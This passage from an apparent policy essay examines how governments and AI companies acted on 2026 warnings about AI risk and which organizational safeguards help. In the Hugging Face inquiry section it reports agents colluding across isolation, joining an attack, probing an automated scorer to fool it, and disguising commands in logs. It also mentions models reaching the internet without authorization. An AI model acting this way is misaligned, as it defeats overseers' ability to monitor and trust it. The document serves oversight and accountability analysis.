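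The choice of tool fits what DellaVigna and colleagues found in American cities. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a company at once, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The legal theory for applying export controls to the use of an AI model was plausible, but nobody had tried it before. In January the House had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law did not cover it. Because the tool was designed to keep technology from foreigners, it also could have locked out some of the Anthropic researchers who were able to fix the flaw.

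The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then, Anthropic had agreed to steps that would make Fable's hacking abilities harder to misuse, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). On the response scale, the government acted on the warning, and it got some extra protection. A less drastic request might have achieved as much, though Sacks says the government tried one first.

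Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the controls. The Defense Department had been trying for months to label the company a "supply chain risk", and the department's head, Pete Hegseth, publicly welcomed the controls. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were the reason for the controls.

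### GPT-5.6 and the secret testing framework

Events two weeks later weaken that suspicion somewhat. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and Sam Altman called it "bad news". The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress. So officials also partly acted on their concern about a company they got on with, although a request that delayed a broad launch by 12 days was narrower and much milder than a 90-minute deadline.

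OpenAI probably had little choice. The Center for American Progress argues that the treatment of Anthropic was a threat to everyone else, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls the government's review "not-so 'voluntary'". Although the government had disclaimed any power to license models, it was in effect deciding when companies could release them.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not reveal its contents. The framework does not cover open models, which anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A voluntary agreement with American companies could hardly bind Chinese developers, whose best models are open. But if an open model matches an American one within months, reviewing the American one gives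 defenders only those months to repair their software.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework on 1 September. Within two weeks it received 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that these records revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October the government refused to release any of 30 further records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the seven-page framework among them.

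Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knew the questions on a hacking test could train its models to pass, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government most. But the executive order classified only the test. Protect Democracy argues that the framework appears to be unclassified, since the government has shown it to companies. The government now claims exemptions that include one for classified information.

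The secrecy makes it impossible to place the government's later decisions on the response scale. The US government has not published thresholds as OpenAI and Anthropic have, so outsiders cannot tell what result would lead it to object to a model, or whether a model has already produced that result and officials did not object.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain has kept up its technical work in response to warnings about AI but has put off legislation. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not published a bill. American officials were in almost the reverse position in June 2026, when they had the power to stop a model but had not finished the test they needed to decide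 whether to do so.

The European Union has gone furthest in legislating on AI. The AI Act's duties on developers of the most capable models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply since August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It said the technical standards for complying with those rules were not ready.

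The proposed delay has a better justification than most of those described earlier. Companies can waste a lot of money complying with a rule before anyone knows what it requires, and existing laws on discrimination and data protection offer some protection in the meantime. But sixteen months is a long time for job applicants whom a faulty system may reject, and critics saw the delay, which many European companies had requested, as a retreat under pressure from industry. The proposal did not postpone the duties on developers of the most capable models, so it is poor evidence that the EU was disregarding warnings about catastrophe.

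European governments also had no say in the American decision of 12 June, though it cut off their citizens along with everyone else. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that treating access to AI as a security matter leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and Washington with little influence over that access. It also suggests that worrying about the most advanced models can draw attention away from basic protections, such as proper login controls. Those protections help whichever model an attacker uses, so they are useful however the dispute about Fable and GPT-5.5 is resolved.

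### When the warning comes from the seller

In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The US government responded mainly by studying the question. Its AI plan that July called for a research hub at the Labor Department to track how AI affects employment. On the response scale, this counts as postponing a decision. Studying the question was a reasonable first step, because nobody knew which jobs would go or which policy would help. But if Amodei is right, the losses could come by 2030, which leaves little time for open-ended study.

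Sacks had a more basic objection to such warnings. In October 2025, while still at the White House, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by adopting rules that keep out their competitors. He repeated the charge after Amodei proposed a law on pacing AI development in November 2026, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). His proposal included mandatory risk assessments, government power to block dangerous training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

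The charge is economically plausible. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million. A delay that applies to every company also tends to keep them in the same order, which benefits whoever is ahead. But lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California largely did, and a government with the power to block training could use it against Anthropic first.

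A warning deserves less weight when it comes from a source that has something to gain from it, but Bayes' rule shows that it can still be evidence of danger. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. A company that profits from alarm would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. Its warning should raise the official's estimate to only 27%. A warning from an independent tester who would warn 80% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't should raise the estimate to 67%. The company's warning should lower the estimate only if the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is.

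The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Sellers usually gain more, and sooner, from calling a product safe than from calling the technology dangerous. Anthropic had the most to lose when it claimed in June that the jailbreak of Fable was trivial, so anyone who discounts Amodei's forecasts should discount that claim at least as heavily. Sacks was not a neutral judge either, since he had helped make the policy of rapid development that the warnings called into question.

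The June episode also tested Amodei's sincerity. Days before the Commerce Department's letter, he had written that governments should be able to block a model if outside testing found unacceptable risks. When the government blocked Anthropic's models, the company complied but objected. The objection was consistent with Amodei's position, though it was also convenient. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei had also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and the letter cited no outside test that anyone could examine.

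A government can often check a warning directly instead of judging the motives of whoever gave it. The National Security Agency can test whether Anthropic's Mythos model can break into computers, and the result doesn't depend on what the company hopes to gain. Nobody can test a forecast about jobs in 2030 this way, so officials have to rely more on their opinion of the forecaster. This may be one reason Anthropic's warnings about hacking led to an executive order, while its warnings about employment led to a research hub.

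### Whether forecasts or incidents moved governments

The table places the main responses on the scale.

| Warning | Kind | Government | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letters, 2023 | Forecast | Britain and the United States | Founded testing institutes, ordered no pause | Partly acted on |
| The same danger, 2025 | Forecast | United States | Revoked Biden's order, narrowed its concern to national security | Weakened |
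| Risks from the most capable models | Forecast | European Union | Imposed legal duties on developers | Acted on |
| The same | Forecast | Britain | Tested models, delayed a promised law | Acted on in testing, postponed in law |
| Job losses, 2025 | Forecast | United States | Planned a research hub | Postponed |
| Mythos's hacking ability, April 2026 | Capability assessment | United States | Set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days | Partly acted on |
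| Jailbreak of Fable, June 2026 | Test result | United States | Forced two models offline for 18 days | Acted on |
| GPT-5.6's abilities, June 2026 | Capability assessment | United States | Asked for a limited release, for 12 days | Partly acted on |

In the United States, years of forecasts led mostly to institutes, reporting requirements and studies. The government restricted a model only after someone had shown officials what it could do. None of these restrictions followed a disaster, so the common belief that governments wait for a catastrophe is too pessimistic here. Trump set the 1 August deadline for the testing framework seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed its role in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so the attack did not prompt the framework. It may have influenced the framework's contents, but those are secret.

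The demonstrations were all about hacking, and the United States already had agencies that understood hacking and a law that one of them could stretch to cover it. No agency had a comparable tool for mass unemployment. The government may therefore have responded differently because of the tools it had, not because demonstrations are more persuasive than forecasts. Testing this would require a case where a government saw a convincing demonstration of a danger that no agency was equipped to handle, or received only a forecast of a danger that an agency could already address.

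The European Union comes close to the second case. Its lawmakers agreed on duties for the most capable models in December 2023, more than two years before Mythos, while the gravest risks were still largely predictions. They could add these duties to a bill they were already considering, the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

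## Which safeguards make organizations more likely to act

Governments restricted AI models mainly where an agency already had a tool suited to the danger. Companies can also prepare tools before they need them, and other industries have developed several, usually after a disaster. Each tool addresses a different problem. An anonymous hotline, for example, helps employees who are afraid to speak, but it would not have helped the two OpenAI employees whose e-mails about unmonitored tests had already reached top executives.

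### Safety staff who can stop the work

Someone responsible for meeting a deadline is in a poor position to judge a warning when acting on it would mean missing that deadline. The usual remedy is to give the decision to people who are not responsible for the schedule.

NASA has tried this twice. After Challenger it created a safety office at headquarters, but safety staff at its centers still depended on the shuttle program for funding. In January 2003 insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. On 1 February Columbia broke apart during reentry, killing all seven astronauts.

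The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority with its own budget, no responsibility for schedule or cost, and the sole power to waive technical requirements. In 1985, a manager in the shuttle program had waived the launch constraint on the O-rings flight after flight. NASA set up such an authority, then replaced it in 2006 with a system in which engineering and safety officials report to headquarters separately from the programs they check.

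The new officials did not always win. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both opposed launching Discovery because foam could still come off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and they accepted this because the crew could take refuge on the space station. The flight was safe. In February 2009 NASA delayed a shuttle launch after a review of about 14 hours, because a fragment had broken off a fuel valve on the previous flight. The shuttle launched in March after more tests. In 2024 NASA brought Boeing's Starliner capsule home without its two astronauts because engineers could not agree that its thrusters were safe. The warning was justified, but it proved to be a false alarm when the capsule landed without trouble.

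The shuttle's 22 flights after Columbia without losing a crew are weak evidence that the new reporting lines helped. It had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two-thirds. The delays of 2009 and 2024 are better evidence, because in 1986 managers overrode the engineers in one evening. But the memory of two lost crews may have contributed to those delays as much as the new reporting lines did.

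Barkett and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for AI companies, with safety staff who can delay or halt a release and whom managers under pressure to ship cannot override. They also want companies to record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them up outside the normal chain of command. This second proposal would cost companies less and may matter more. Under it, OpenAI's executives would have had to respond to the substance of the e-mails about unmonitored tests.

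OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not have an independent veto, because the chief executive appoints its members and can reject its advice. Even a formal veto could fail if its holder can be dismissed for using it, or if everyone else starts leaving safety to that person.

### No-fault incident reporting

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had a reporting program and warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA, an example of structural secrecy across an industry.

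The US aviation regulator, the FAA, opened a national reporting program the next year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes names before anyone else sees the report. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. The system has collected more than two million reports, enough for analysts to notice when the same chart or procedure has misled several different crews.

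Fatal airline accidents in the United States have since become rare, but nobody can say how much the reports contributed, because the same crash also led the FAA to require alarms that warn pilots of rising ground, and aircraft and training improved too. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. Amy Edmondson found in 1996 that better-led hospital units reported more drug errors, apparently because staff felt freer to speak. If one unit makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20%, the safer unit files 16 reports and the more dangerous one files 8. A manager who rewards low counts would therefore reward the more dangerous unit.

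A report can also achieve nothing if no one is required to act on it. In November 2018, after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, American pilots complained about the aircraft through the system, and one captain called its manual "criminally insufficient". US airlines kept flying the plane until after the second crash in March 2019.

Barkett and colleagues propose an anonymous, no-fault reporting system for AI, which might have helped in 2026. If other developers had heard within days about the unauthorized internet access that an OpenAI team observed in late May, Anthropic might have searched its own records several weeks earlier than it did. But immunity for individuals would not have been enough, because OpenAI had more reason to fear lawsuits, embarrassment and better-informed rivals than its team had to fear a penalty. The system would also need to protect companies, at least for what they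 report early.

### Premortems and appointed critics

In a premortem, a method devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its project has failed and each member writes down why. Asking everyone to name flaws is meant to counter silence in meetings, where pointing one out normally seems a little disloyal.

There is less evidence for premortems than their popularity suggests. Advocates often say that premortems make people 30% better at identifying the causes of future outcomes, citing a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. In that experiment, people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain to have happened, but the researchers did not check whether the reasons were right. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked students to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Students who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than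 those who criticized it in other ways, which is an improvement only if they had been overconfident.

Appointed critics, or devil's advocates, have a better experimental record. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found in 1986 that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations on a business case than groups that sought consensus. The consensus groups enjoyed themselves more, which may be why organizations tend to stop appointing critics. Genuine dissent seems to work better still. Nemeth and colleagues found in experiments published in 2001 that a person who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than one who had been told to disagree. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey reported in 2002 that groups whose members truly differed also searched more evenly for evidence on both sides. A company therefore can't fully make up for losing its most worried researchers by asking someone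 else to argue their position.

An appointed critic can also be right and have no effect. After the Yom Kippur War, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its prevailing assessments. According to Israeli press reports, the unit's head warned several times in the weeks before 7 October 2023 that Hamas might attack, but the prevailing assessment did not change.

Still, a premortem takes only an hour or two, so weak evidence is enough to justify trying one. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, user scores were good but some testers were uneasy. A team told to assume that the update had gone badly would have had to explain how that could happen when users liked it, and flattery is one of the more obvious explanations.

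### Forecasts from many employees

A company can also use an internal prediction market to learn what its staff believe without passing the information through layers of management. Employees trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, such as a product launching on time, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Employees can express doubts by trading, without having to write a memo that contradicts their boss.

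*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) examines prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed company. The markets' forecasts had a mean squared error up to 25% lower than those of the companies' own experts, which means the typical error was up to about 13% smaller. Google's market overpriced outcomes that would be good for Google, but this optimistic bias faded as traders gained experience, and the better traders bet against it.

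Even a small bias could change a safety decision. The company in the earlier example should delay its model if the chance of a loss exceeds 4%. If the true chance is 6% but an optimistic market estimate is 3%, the company will go ahead.

Accurate forecasts may also go unused. US intelligence agencies ran a forecasting market for about a decade and paid for research showing that crowds of forecasters could do well. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2023), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed people involved about why the agencies made so little use of the results. They attributed this more to the organizations than to the quality of the forecasts. Crowd forecasts did not fit easily into analysts' usual reports, and few policymakers asked for them.

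Forecasts of AI accidents bring two further problems. If a company pauses because people bet on an accident, the accident doesn't happen and they lose their bets. Conditional contracts avoid this by refunding everyone if the company pauses. The second problem is that serious accidents are rare. If each had a 4% chance of happening, a company would need 75 questions to expect three accidents, so it would learn very slowly whether its market was accurate. Questions about smaller events would settle faster. In the spring of 2026, for example, OpenAI could have asked its staff whether a model under test would reach the internet without permission within 90 days. Some of them already knew of similar incidents and would presumably have bet yes.

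### Evaluators inside AI companies

All of these remedies depend on people the company employs. Outsiders have no career there to protect, but until recently they mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors a model and responds to trouble, which testing the model alone cannot reveal.

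Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff got desks and company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026; roughly, "Six independent evaluators move in at Anthropic").

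METR had already been working at Anthropic since August, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Over eleven weeks, its staff did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

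Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for AI research at a doubling of the rate of progress. In its August risk report, the company told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR's staff also read the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two "seems plausible" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

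On the response scale, Anthropic had weakened its own warning before making it public. The public sentence was not false, and someone with a central estimate below two could defend it. But like the chief executive's summary that a model "passed", it left out how close the estimate was. Only an outsider who could read both versions could point this out.

Readers still have to trust METR. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That aim is reasonable for a report on accelerating AI research, but the redactions make the conclusion hard to check. Readers at least know that evidence was redacted and whether the findings depended on it, because METR had negotiated the right to disclose both.

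METR also got Anthropic to reconsider a safety argument. It reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and judged that the part on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) then published a second review, based on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. This is modest evidence that outside review improves the arguments companies publish, but it does not show that such review has led a company to delay anything.

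### OpenAI's four assessors

In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months |
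| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its own tests missed | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

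Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

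OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research has better publication terms than one might expect. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe its own limits an essential part of the agreement.

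It is doubtful that these terms would have helped before the Hugging Face attack. The warnings that mattered then were an internal team's observation in May and e-mails between two employees and executives. An assessor who can speak only to approved people and can't read the chat would have been unlikely to find either. Transluce also isn't allowed to publish results about models that exist only inside the company, and about 95% of the agents on the models' message board ran on such a model. But it can give its full findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's board, so warnings can also reach the board without going through the managers responsible for the schedule.

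Goodfire is the least independent of the four. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which speaks well of it, but a company that might sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms.

METR has also red-teamed OpenAI's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, which means that it looked for ways around them.

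### The Hugging Face inquiry

The outside inquiry into the attack itself shows how honest an investigation can be without being fully independent. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe its terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three of them, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and took no payment. OpenAI could redact anything not yet public, but it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in a few places, which they marked.

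They learned that about 1,200 models' agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how an automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry. It covered 26 June to 13 July, but the investigators concentrated on the last seven days, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at those. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. The inquiry therefore explains how the models behaved, but not why a team's observation in May went no further, why staff let a test continue on 27 June, or why testing resumed on 7 July.

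The investigators also had little time. Even if all three had read for ten hours a day for six days, they would have had less than 11 minutes for each of the more than a thousand transcripts OpenAI supplied. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that the investigators had to rely on OpenAI's model Sol to read most of the material, although Sol had itself taken part in the activity. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan of GovAI calling the AI tools used for this work "super, super unreliable". Some of the records were also false, because agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale.

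The investigators did not have access to the unreleased model behind most of the agents, and they received much fuller data only near the end. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" during their last time on site. If the investigation had ended a day or two earlier, they might have published a significantly different account in good faith.

An inquiry with these limits can still be worth having. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for bringing them in early and called the exercise an excellent precedent, and OpenAI drew on their findings in its own report. But airlines do not set the scope when the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates a crash. Barkett and colleagues want a similar board for AI, independent of both industry and regulator, that publishes its findings in full. The NTSB can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations,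 so even under that model, an organization could receive the findings and not act on them.

### Who chooses the auditor

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the choice of auditor can matter. Factories there hired and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

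METR and Transluce already refuse payment from the companies they assess, which removes one of the two conflicts of interest. The other remains because OpenAI and Anthropic choose their evaluators and decide what those evaluators may see. An evaluator whose main asset is access has a reason to protect it, even if nobody threatens to take it away. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether a model is deceptive.

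### Promises made before the bad news

A company can shut out an evaluator or weaken a rule just when either becomes inconvenient. In Bénabou's model of shared denial, people who have committed to a project ignore bad news or punish whoever brings it, because the news spoils their hopes without undoing the work. If everyone expects this, denial becomes safer because nobody will challenge it. Guaranteeing that the news will come out anyway makes denial less attractive from the start, so a company should make it difficult beforehand to shut out evaluators or weaken rules.

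In the earlier numerical example, a person surrounded by deniers was 0.3 better off joining them. Suppose dissenters have enough protection that, with probability x, the bad news comes back after the work is done but before the outcome arrives. The denier's hope, worth 2, then turns into dread, worth −1. This lowers the expected value of denial by 3x, so a person is no longer better off joining the deniers once x exceeds 10%. Protection can therefore discourage denial without exposing every warning, as long as it makes people doubt that they can keep one hidden.

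A guarantee works only if the organization can't easily withdraw it. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when the higher thresholds approached. A whistleblower law is firmer, because the company can't repeal it. Contracts with evaluators fall in between. OpenAI rightly agreed to Apollo's right to publish before either side knew what Apollo would find. But that pilot lasts four months, and Transluce's lasts six weeks, so after an embarrassing report the company could honor every term and then not renew. A contract that ran for several years, or that only the board's safety committee could end, would be a stronger commitment.

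### How strong the evidence is

The table runs from the strongest evidence to the weakest. The order would be different if it reflected how much each remedy might achieve.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Use in AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors whom the company neither chooses nor pays | A randomized field experiment on factories, in which pollution fell | Never tested |
| Internal forecasting markets | Comparisons with experts at three companies, on accuracy only | Used at Google for business questions, with no published test on the dangers of AI |
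| Appointed critics | Laboratory experiments on the quality of recommendations | No published test |
| Premortems | Laboratory experiments on confidence and the number of reasons given | No published test |
| No-fault incident reporting | Decades of use in aviation, with no controlled comparison | Never tested across the industry |
| Safety staff with a veto | A few launch decisions at NASA, for and against | No published test of a veto that the chief executive can't override |
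| Embedded evaluators on the company's terms | A handful of reports, one of which led a company to revise its argument | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Guarantees for dissenters | A mathematical model | Partly in force through whistleblower law, with no measured results |

The safeguard that AI companies have taken furthest therefore ranks near the bottom, mostly because it is new. It could move up quickly if Apollo, METR and Transluce publish what they asked to see, what the companies refused to show them, and what the companies did about the findings.

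Only the experiment in Gujarat shows a safeguard changing what organizations did as well as what they or others knew, and there a regulator backed the auditors. Without that kind of backing, decision-makers may not ask for better information, just as American policymakers did not ask for the crowd forecasts.

AI companies could fill some of the gaps in the evidence themselves with little effort. A company that runs dozens of large test campaigns a year could hold a premortem for a randomly chosen half of them, then compare the two halves by how many serious problems staff caught before the tests began and how many turned up only afterwards.
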